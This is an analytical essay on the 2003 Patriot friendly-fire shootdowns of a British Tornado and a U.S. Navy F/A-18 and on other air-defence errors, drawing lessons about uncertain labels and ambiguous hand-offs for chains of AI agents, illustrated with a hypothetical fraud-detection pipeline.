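# Friendly fire by automated air defences and its lessons for chained AI agents

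## How an air defence system decides to fire, and how an AI agent pipeline resembles it

A ground-based air defence system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, separates threats from harmless traffic, and launches missiles at the threats. Warships carry similar systems. Computers handle most of the steps between the first radar echo and the launch, because a short-range ballistic missile leaves defenders minutes or less to respond. Several times, these systems have shot down a civilian airliner or a friendly aircraft. Militaries call the latter fratricide or friendly fire.

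Official inquiries into those cases traced how a wrong result at one step became the starting point for the next. Software companies now build similar chains from AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools such as databases or payment systems. The more closely these chains resemble air defence systems, the more of the earlier lessons apply to them.

### From radar echo to intercept

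The U.S. Army fielded the Patriot air defence system in 1984. A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, antennas and a truck-mounted control station. Only the control station has people in it during a battle, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997). White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* describes a crew of three: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The officer authorises fire and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019).

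One level up, a battalion headquarters controls up to six batteries. A tactical director and an assistant sit there at two consoles much like the battery's own, as the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter, explains. Their computer merges the tracks that arrive from the batteries, neighbouring battalions and higher command, and resolves conflicts when those sources disagree about whose aircraft something is. It also works out which battery should engage which target, except for ballistic missiles. (The manuals predate the 2003 war in Iraq, and software changed in between, so they are a guide to the design more than to the exact screens that the crews of 2003 had in front of them.)

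Suppose an object enters the battery's sector. The computer steers the radar beam electronically, without rotating the antenna, and nobody sits at the radar. The crew contributed to detection during set-up, when they entered the battery's position, the terrain that blocks the radar's view and the boundaries of the sector. Once the radar has a steady return, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and height, to which it will later attach labels. A symbol appears on the crew's screens, and an operator can select it with a cursor to see the object's data, including its flight path so far.

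Next, the computer classifies the object by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself. The 1997 manual's list of what an operator can do to a single track includes setting its identity, querying it by radio, viewing its data and history, and dropping it, but not changing its classification.

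The crew has more discretion over identification, which means deciding who the object belongs to. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists six labels (friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile) and two modes for assigning them, automatic and manual.

The computer then ranks the hostile tracks by threat and proposes an order of engagement. Whether the battery may fire depends on the rules of engagement and on a weapons control status set on the console. The rules of engagement specify when a crew may fire and on whose authority. Under "weapons hold", the crew fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. "Weapons tight" permits fire only at tracks identified as hostile, while "weapons free" permits it at anything not positively identified as a friend. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an insider's account by an engineering psychologist at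 the Army Research Laboratory, says the crew's role is to use context and information the radar lacks to judge whether a target is valid.

After the command to fire, the rest is automatic. The launcher runs through its countdown and loads guidance data into the missile, the radar picks the missile up in flight, and the computer on the ground steers it towards the target. A crew can still intervene, and the console offers three ways of doing it:

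- "Engage hold" forbids automatic launches against one chosen target.
- "Cease fire" stops further launches at the target but lets missiles already in the air fly on.
- "Hold fire" stops the engagement and also destroys any missile already on its way.

A crew can also put its launchers on standby.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, estimates that for a ballistic missile, detection takes about 20 seconds, the crew takes about 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the track, and selecting a launcher and loading the missile takes about 20 seconds. The shorter-range Iraqi missiles of the time were in the air for three to four minutes. An officer whom White interviewed said the time for the decision itself could be as little as 30 seconds.

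### Identification friend or foe

The main technical aid to identifying aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe). A transmitter sends a coded radio question, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes five modes of IFF, which can work alone or together. Two matter for the cases of 2003. Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, is an unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes it much harder for an enemy to pose as a friendly aircraft.

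A correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile. An enemy missile will not reply, but neither will a friendly aircraft whose equipment has lost power, or an airliner that never carried the military codes. The check can also fail because the battery has not loaded the codes for a given mode. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for the much smaller Stinger missile, reflects this. A correct Mode 4 reply gives "friend". Without one, the identification device switches to the less secure Mode 3, where a reply gives "possible friend". If that fails too, the result is "unknown".

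An "unknown" label can still become a reason to fire in two ways. Under weapons free, a crew may engage any track that has not been identified as a friend. In the Patriot software of 2003, a missing IFF reply was also one of the criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile, according to the Ministry of Defence. A single dead transponder could therefore corrupt both the identity label and the missile classification, so a crew would have learned very little from seeing them agree.

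Silent friends were not rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the Iraq war and that training exercises had shown the same weakness for years. In the 30 days the board examined, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If IFF had been faulty on just 1% of those sorties (a made-up rate, for illustration), silent friends would have made about 410 flights.

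### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

A switch on the console sets the system to semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after a person authorises the engagement, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Bertuccelli calls these management by consent and management by exception. The difference matters most when the crew is confused or late, because in automatic mode the system will fire if they do nothing.

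Automatic mode also changes the crew's job from operating the system to supervising it. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person watches a computer's reports on a process and steps in when needed.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, the first operational American defence against long-range ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The evidence is a single conversation, in which a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor said the company had adapted the logic from Safeguard, but the account fits the design. Safeguard was meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, at the edge of space, where there is no friendly traffic and a human decision would come too late. Once someone had given the go-ahead, the computer controlled the engagement. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning friendly jets, where it is far more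 likely to mislabel an aircraft. In Hawley's view, it inherited something close to an all-or-nothing setting, with few points at which operators could influence the engagement logic as it ran. Operators do have override buttons, but they have to notice a problem in time to use them.

The Army saw some of this at the start, and its 1984 guidance told units not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, but the timing was too tight for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board found that by 2003 the operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software, which encouraged automation bias. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for such a design, but objected that crews in Iraq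 in 2003 faced only a few missiles among many friendly aircraft.

### The same chain built from AI agents

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which one agent's output is the next one's input. For example, a payments company might use a pipeline of three agents. A monitoring agent reads transactions and flags an account that has sent six payments to new recipients in one night, from a phone the company has not seen before. A labelling agent then checks the account's history and labels the account fraudulent. Given that label, a closing agent closes the account and freezes the money in it.

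Suppose the customer has bought a new phone and is moving house, and the six payments went to a landlord, a removal firm and some tradesmen. The flag was reasonable but the label was wrong, and the closing agent had no reason of its own to doubt the label. The company may even have texted the customer to ask for confirmation and got no answer because the customer was asleep. Like a missing IFF reply, that silence is only weak evidence that the label was right.

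| Stage | Patriot battery | Fraud pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and track | Radar picks up an object; computer opens a track | Monitoring agent flags an account and opens a case |
| Classification | Aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile? | Labelling agent: house move, stolen login or scam? |
| Identification | Friendly, hostile or unknown? | Labelling agent: the real customer or an impostor? |
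| Decision | Crew authorises (semi-automatic) or can only veto (automatic) | Staff approve each closure, or can only veto it |
| Action | Launcher fires | Closing agent closes the account |
| Last chance to stop | Destruct command to the missile in flight | Staff reopen the account before payments bounce |

The comparison is inexact in places. One computer in the control station does nearly all of Patriot's automated processing, so the hand-offs that can go wrong are mostly between the computer and its crew, or between battery and battalion. The fraud pipeline has a hand-off between each agent and the next, possibly with no person involved in any of them. Patriot's computer also chooses from a short list of fixed labels, whereas a language model writes prose, which can pass a doubt on to the next agent ("unusual, but consistent with a house move") or leave it out. The most obvious difference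 is the stakes, since the company can apologise and reopen the account.

### The cases and the paper behind them

Five shoot-downs have left enough official paper to follow an error along the chain:

- **July 1988:** the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner; the U.S. Navy's formal investigation is public with redactions.
- **March 2003:** a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet; the Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.
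- **April 2003:** a Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 fighter over Iraq; the public sources are the Defense Science Board's summary and Hawley's accounts.
- **January 2020:** an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752; Iran's civil aviation authority published a final report.
- **December 2024:** the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18; Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reported on the Navy's command investigation after its publication.

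The list leaves out the American F-16 that another U.S. aircraft, not an air defence battery or ship, shot down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the military attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting".

The public record on the two Patriot cases is particularly thin. The British document is a six-page, non-technical summary of a full board of inquiry. The Defense Science Board's complete report is classified, and according to its public summary there is "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The U.S. Army's board reports are also classified, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes phrases from them and is the closest public source to their contents. Hawley had warned the Army against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so was not a neutral reader.

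The American and British investigations also emphasised different causes. The Defense Department's news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board, which shared information with the American investigators, listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and most of the other seven concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it.

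Even if every page were public, there would be another gap, because armed forces open an inquiry when an aircraft is lost but hardly ever when an operator rechecks a hostile label and decides not to fire. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003, of which two, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. That rate does not measure how many wrong labels appeared on Patriot screens that spring, or how many of them crews caught. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991 but gives no number.

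## Classification: the Tornado taken for a missile, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado bomber returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, both died. (British documents date the loss to 22 March because it was still 11.48 p.m. GMT.) The Patriot computer had classified their aircraft, ZG710, as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence.

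### The descent

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence, ground staff had checked its IFF before engine start and found it working. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began to descend. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) puts the starting height at about 23,000 feet.

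A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that the battery had successfully engaged one the day before and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. As the Tornado came down, the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. An IFF query brought no reply. The rules of engagement let a battery fire at such a missile in self-defence, so the crew launched an interceptor, which struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

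The Board of Inquiry named eight contributory factors. It did not rank them, but its wording ("would have prevented", "probably", "might") gives a rough idea of how much it thought some of them mattered. Sorted by the stage they affected, they are:

| Stage | Contributory factor | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Aircraft routing and airspace control | Planners who allowed for the Patriot positions might have chosen another route |
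| Planning | Orders and instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |
| Classification | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Far too broad for the threat from Iraq |
| Classification and identification | The Tornado's IFF | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the engagement |
| Identification | Patriot IFF procedures | The lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more probable |
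| Identification and decision | Autonomous operation of the battery | A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friend |
| Decision | Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft with the wrong label |
| Decision | Firing doctrine and training | Had the crew waited, the label would probably have changed |

### Criteria for every anti-radiation missile in the world

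The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. An anti-radiation missile descends fast towards a radar. A jet landing at an air base does the same for part of its approach if there is a radar ahead of it. McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes the Tornado's approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until just short of the base and then dives. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

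The Army sends Patriot units all over the world, and broad criteria help them recognise unfamiliar anti-radiation missiles that could destroy their radars. But broader criteria also take in more ordinary aircraft, so whether they are worth using depends on what the enemy can fire. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, so any incoming track labelled as an anti-radiation missile was mislabelled, although the crew could not have known that in the first days.

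McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters could have narrowed the criteria in the field by passing tighter ones by voice to the crew, who would have typed them in. The thesis cites no source for that procedure, so it is hard to tell how practical it was.

The Army also had some warning. Hawley found that Patriot had already misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators could compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. That assumption was doubtful, because operators believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

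*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) compares the Tornado case to AI, where training data and model weights can contain the kind of error that was once an engineering failure. Patriot's criteria were explicit, however, so an analyst could have compared them with a list of Iraqi weapons before the war. A language model that labels accounts "fraudulent" has no equivalent list of thresholds to check.

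### A dead transponder and missing codes

The Board thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason the Tornado's IFF did not respond. Investigators found that certain power failures in the IFF might not show in the cockpit. There were procedures for returning to base without IFF, but an aircrew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

Early accounts suggested that the dead airmen were at fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the crew had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with another Patriot battery, recalled published claims that the crew had failed to switch on their IFF. The Board found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that the navigator had not switched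 the IFF off, either accidentally or deliberately.

The battery's equipment for sending Mode 4 queries worked throughout, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. This fault and the aircraft's were each easy to miss while the other side's equipment worked. Aircraft that answered on Mode 4 appeared as friends, so the missing Mode 1 codes did no visible harm. But if an aircraft's Mode 4 failed, the battery had no second test and could not distinguish the aircraft from an object with no IFF.

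Having the codes might not have saved ZG710. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) described a complete power failure in the aircraft's IFF, which would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well. That would fit the Board's finding of no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The Board nevertheless concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more probable, perhaps because it could not establish which parts of the equipment had lost power.

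Other units had a chance to notice that the aircraft's IFF was not replying. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it reported nothing wrong with ZG710. Yet according to UPI, various radar units said afterwards that the IFF had not worked once the aircraft was airborne. McCarthy suggests that the Rapier unit may have had a fault itself, failed to send a query, or failed to notice that no reply came. A missing reply is easy to overlook because it does not generate a message that someone has to deal with. The IFF seemed to be working because no fault was reported at take-off, and its failure to reply on the return flight then contributed to the aircraft being classified as a missile.

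Friendly aircraft could also fail to reply even when their transponders weren't broken. According to Government Executive's account of an Army briefing on lessons from the war, so many units had sent queries during earlier tests and exercises that the transponders jammed. Adding air defence units, each with its own interrogator, could therefore make the check less reliable for all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer a Mode 4 query and that a missile never answers. A single silence then multiplies the odds that the track is a missile by 20. If the cause is a dead power supply, a second query adds almost no information, because an aircraft that was silent the first time will be silent every time. Treating the second silence as independent evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 20 again, for a total factor of 400.

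The Patriot computer had already counted the Tornado's missing transponder reply towards labelling it a missile. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the battery as "re-interrogating" the track before firing. To the operators, this would have seemed to confirm the label, but the query went to the same dead transponder and so could not provide independent confirmation.

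### A battery without its data link

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The Board thought that this might have contributed to the difficulty in getting the Mode 1 codes. It also meant that the crew received no wider picture of the airspace. The Board considered that such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

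A wider picture could have included evidence that did not depend on ZG710's transponder. ZG710 was flying as one of a pair, and the other Tornado's IFF was working, according to The Cove. Air traffic control had cleared ZG710 to land. These facts about where the aircraft had come from and what it was doing could have provided an independent check, which repeating the IFF query could not.

In principle the crew could have asked headquarters about the track by radio, but McCarthy thinks the relay was too slow and that there was probably not enough time to speak to someone there and establish that the track was no threat. Keeping the battery out of action until its equipment arrived would have left ground troops with less protection from the missiles Iraq was firing. But the battery went into operation with the same permission to fire in self-defence as a fully equipped one, despite having far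 less information to guide its decisions.

### Ten seconds, one minute or three minutes

Published figures for the time available differ so much that they probably measure different things.

The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide. This was probably the time they would have had to act if the track had been a missile. The Times took it to be the time the Tornado needed to fly the 16 miles to the battery, but that would require a speed of 960 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound. At 500 miles per hour, the Tornado would have taken nearly two minutes.

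The Cove gives three minutes, measured from the moment the computer classified the aircraft as a missile to the moment of its destruction. That interval would include the crew's checks, the launch sequence and the interceptor's flight. The same article also gives about one minute for the decision, so its author evidently saw no conflict. Still, three minutes looks long. The Board said that the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent, and it had lost only about 5,000 feet when the interceptor hit. Spread over three minutes, that is under 1,700 feet a minute, which is a gentle descent and hardly the dive that McCarthy describes. Over one minute it would be steep. (The starting height is a newspaper's round figure, so this is only a rough check.)

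The shortest time given, less than ten seconds, comes from Hawley, who drew on the Army's classified inquiries. Hawley mentions it in passing while describing how little time Patriot crews have against ballistic missiles, and doesn't say when the interval starts or ends. It could be the time left after the crew had checked the track, or the time they actually took.

The explanation for the error depends on how long the crew had to decide. The Board found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If they had a minute and used ten seconds of it, they could have waited, and their training to react quickly and trust the system did more harm than time pressure. If they had only ten seconds, waiting meant letting what looked like a missile continue towards them. The public evidence does not establish how long they had,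 although the Board's criticism of firing doctrine makes more sense if they had time to spare.

### Self-defence or eight causes

Britain published its summary on 14 May 2004. An American account published the same day, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, reported that U.S. Central Command had found no negligence by the Patriot crew and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement.

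Central Command and the British Board drew different conclusions from the crew's compliance with the rules. Central Command seems to have treated it as largely settling the question of the Patriot side's conduct, which left the aircraft's transponder as the cause. The British Board treated the rules themselves as a cause, which makes sense if a crew can obey them all and still kill two allies. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame and that the rules had not been robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft without working IFF from being classified as a missile. Rules of engagement cannot stop a computer from assigning a label, but they could have required further evidence before a crew fired because of one.

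A British coroner, Andrew Walker, was harsher in 2006. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that he called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticised the siting of an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path, and found the crew inadequately trained. The Board had described the same crew as fully trained, but the two descriptions can both be true because the Board meant training in recognising generic threats, not in spotting false alarms.

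McCarthy extends the British approach with a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety. The method treats safety as a problem of control. Each person or organisation in charge of part of a system acts on a mental model of what is happening, and accidents tend to follow when that model no longer matches reality. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as designed. McCarthy asks what people believed, and why, at each level of command from the battery up to the combined headquarters in Qatar.

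The Patriot crew believed that Mode 4 would be enough to identify friendly aircraft. The airmen believed their IFF was working, and the RAF wing that sent them out believed they would get a cockpit warning if it failed. McCarthy suggests that battalion headquarters may have thought it safe to let the battery work alone because IFF would still protect friendly aircraft. If so, several apparently separate safeguards all depended on one transponder.

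McCarthy worked mainly from the public British and American summaries, so the thesis interprets that night's events but adds no new evidence. Some of the beliefs it describes are guesses. Because its method finds shortcomings at every level it examines, it is more useful for seeing how they were connected than for judging which mattered most. The Board's wording is still the best guide to their relative importance, and its firmest statement is that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The transponder was therefore decisive in a narrow sense, but this does not explain why so much depended on it.

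### What the label left out

The computer classified the track as an anti-radiation missile because it fell within a very wide set of flight profiles and had not answered an IFF query. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. A track that barely met the criteria would get the same symbol as one that matched a known missile perfectly.

Operators could still check some of the data behind the symbol. Riggs describes a tab on the Patriot console that showed whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. But an operator needed time to open the tab and a reason to doubt the symbol.

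The label also changed what the crew was allowed to do. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its mission was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. If the computer had labelled ZG710 an unknown aircraft, the battery would have had no mission to shoot it down. Because ZG710 was labelled a missile, the crew was permitted to fire, and had a strong reason to do so quickly because the label implied that they were the target. The choice between "aircraft" and "missile" was the most uncertain step in the chain, yet it was treated as settled in nearly every later step.

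After the war, the way crews engaged a target still depended on its classification. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a later Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, but typically engage anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. An aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile would therefore still lose the protection of the manual-only rule.

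Hawley writes that algorithms like Patriot's work in a "black-and-white world" and leave the ambiguous cases to human operators. This only works if the operators can tell which cases are ambiguous. A crew with 50 tracks on its screens needs labels, since nobody could reason through the raw radar data for each one. But a label presents a probable classification as a fact, and whoever acts on it next, whether a missile crew or an AI agent that closes bank accounts, can't know how weak the evidence was unless that information comes with it. For ZG710, a short note would have been enough: matches a generic profile, no Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 not checked.

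## Hand-offs: the F/A-18 and the order that fired the missiles, April 2003

Ten days after the loss of the Tornado, two Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18C fighter over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. White and another F/A-18 pilot were returning from the Karbala area to their aircraft carrier, USS Kitty Hawk. Central Command's first press release, which Space Daily carried, gave the time as about 11.30 p.m. on 2 April. Commanders had by then added a safeguard against another mistaken launch, but the order that lifted it also caused the missiles to fire.

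### False missiles on the screens

Patriot crews in Kuwait knew before the invasion that their screens could show missiles that did not exist. Riggs was with the battalion that later shot White down, and was in its operations centre when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. More often, the false tracks seemed to correspond to no aircraft. One officer wrote daily reports about the problem for higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

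A battery in Jordan had the same trouble, but the units in Kuwait did not hear about it. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, lists among the war's failures that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about anomalies. White's father told Riggs that the only warning his son's squadron received was the news about the Tornado. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots had already fired at false targets in 1991.

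American aircraft also endangered Patriot batteries. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar, damaging it but hurting nobody, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and it had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. The pilot believed that the radar had targeted the aircraft and took this as evidence that the battery was Iraqi. One F-16 pilot remarked in The National Interest's *Fact* that "the Patriots scared the Hell out of us."

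### A second look

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby cannot fire until someone returns it to ready status, even if the computer recommends firing. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. According to Riggs, the battalion had the final say and could still launch without higher approval.

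The batteries meanwhile stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, because these left too little time for a person to approve each step. Keeping the launchers on standby must have looked like a good compromise, because the computer would prepare the engagement at full speed while people kept control of the last step.

The effect of bringing launchers to "ready" depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, it only prepares them, because the crew still has to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires at a threatening missile track as soon as a launcher is available. If such a track is already on the screen, only the standby setting prevents a launch, so bringing a launcher to ready fires the missile. Anyone who wanted to check the track again had to do so before giving the order.

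This arrangement was at most ten days old the night White died. It also divided the relevant knowledge between the batteries, which each had their own mode setting, and battalion headquarters, where the tactical director gave the order to ready the launchers.

### From the first report to the launch

Central Command released a summary of its investigation on 10 December 2004, more than 20 months after the shoot-down. Its wording survives in press reports, chiefly those of NBC News and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley and Riggs add details, though Riggs relied largely on unnamed Army sources. Put together, they give this sequence:

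1. A Patriot battery detected what its operators took for an Iraqi missile and notified battalion headquarters.
2. Headquarters designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile. Its operators concluded that they and the troops they were defending were the target. Riggs identifies this unit as Echo Battery and says the computer had predicted an impact on Echo's own position.
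4. The tactical director at headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. Echo's launchers came to ready, and the system, still in automatic mode, launched two interceptors.
6. White radioed that he had seen the launches, two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and tried to evade. In less than ten seconds the missiles had destroyed his aircraft.

Echo's screens showed a destroyed ballistic missile, and the crew was at first euphoric.

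### One order, two meanings

According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to get ready to engage, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it "in the heat of impending action". On this account, Echo Battery fired because it carried out the order exactly, although nobody had decided to fire.

Central Command's wording is less clear about what headquarters intended. In the passage that NBC News quoted, headquarters ordered the battery to "launch status", which sounds like Hawley's version. But in the same passage, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds as though they meant to fire. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Whatever the director intended, that accurately describes the order's effect, because the battery was in automatic mode with a missile track on its screen.

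Riggs's sources give Hawley some support. They said that the missiles were leaving the launchers before anyone could check the target's speed on the console, and that the order had in effect "cocked the gun". That fits a crew who thought there was another step to come, but also one who had run out of time.

The location of the main error depends on what the director meant. If the director meant the battery to fire, the hand-off between headquarters and battery worked, and the fault was in the track. If the director meant it only to prepare, the hand-off also failed, and the battery launched on a false alarm that people were still considering. Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the public summary did not specify how.

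A reply from the battery stating the consequence ("we are in automatic, ready means launch") would have taken a few seconds and exposed the misunderstanding. It is easy to build software that allows the same misunderstanding. Suppose a supervisor tells the closing agent in a fraud pipeline to get an account ready for closure, but someone has configured that agent to execute any closure that is ready. The instruction seems clear to both of them, but the agent closes an account that the supervisor only wanted prepared.

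### Two batteries, perhaps one cause

Central Command said the corroborating reports had made operators at both batteries and headquarters "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The reports should have raised the operators' confidence less if they were not independent of one another.

Headquarters had no radar of its own and worked from tracks that others sent it. Its agreement with the batteries was largely based on their own information, so it added little independent confirmation. The remaining evidence came from two radars of the same general design, which ran similar software and watched the same part of the sky.

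Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had earlier testified to Congress about Patriot's 1991 failures, describes in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* how two such radars could together create a false missile. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to reach an object and return. Suppose radar A receives a pulse from radar B that has bounced off an aircraft. If A mistakes this for an echo of its own pulse, it will calculate the wrong distance and may open a track on a "ghost".

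Let dt be the delay between A's pulse and B's, and dR the extra distance from B to the aircraft compared with A. The stray pulse then arrives later than A's own echo would, and A places the ghost beyond the aircraft by

(c × dt + dR) / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because a radar assumes that the pulse made a round trip. With both radars equally far from the aircraft and a delay of 100 microseconds, the ghost would appear 15 kilometres behind it. If the delay also drifted by 6 microseconds every second, the ghost would seem to move at about 900 metres per second relative to the aircraft, which is close to the top speed Riggs gives for Iraqi missiles. (The delays are made up for illustration.)

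Radar B could also receive A's pulses, so a single case of interference could put a false missile on both batteries' screens. The second battery's report would then be little further evidence of a real missile. However, by the same arithmetic, B's ghost would appear too near by the same distance that A's appeared too far, so the two ghosts would generally be in different places. A careful comparison of positions might have shown that the batteries were not tracking the same missile. The public accounts say that the operators believed the tracks matched, but do not give the positions.

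Matching tracks may have been a weak point. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that this could confuse the computer. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists post-war improvements that include software for better "correlation of airborne objects", meaning the matching of tracks that belong to the same object. The Army did not link that change to White's death specifically.

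Postol's explanation is a guess, as its title indicates, and interference may have worked differently that night. But the batteries' agreement would have been weak evidence even without a ghost. If both radars were tracking White's aircraft and both computers applied similar criteria, whatever made the first computer mistake it for a missile could easily have caused the second to make the same mistake.

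Riggs's sources did, however, mention "further corroboration" of an enemy launch, without identifying it. A report from a different type of sensor would have deserved much more weight than one from a second Patriot, but such reports were hard to get. The Army's information paper lists a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over two communications networks, and says Patriot would probably be the only system to detect the short-range ones. Operators therefore could not treat the lack of reports from other sensors as a sign that a track was false.

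### A misidentified jet or a missile that never existed

Central Command and Hawley agree that Patriot missiles killed White and that there was no Iraqi missile, but they disagree about what the batteries were tracking.

| | Central Command, 2004 | Hawley, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Object behind the track | White's F/A-18, which operators took for a missile | None: radar interference produced a false track |
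| Why the interceptor hit the jet | The jet was the target | The interceptor's seeker found the jet while looking for a missile |
| The order from headquarters | Put the battery on "launch status" to stop the missile | Meant as preparation |
| Conduct of the soldiers | Violated launch procedures | Did what the Army had trained them to do |

The newer PAC-3 interceptor destroys its target by colliding with it, and switches on its own seeker as it approaches the place where the target should be. Hawley argues that the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that night, found none, and locked on to an F/A-18 that was "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

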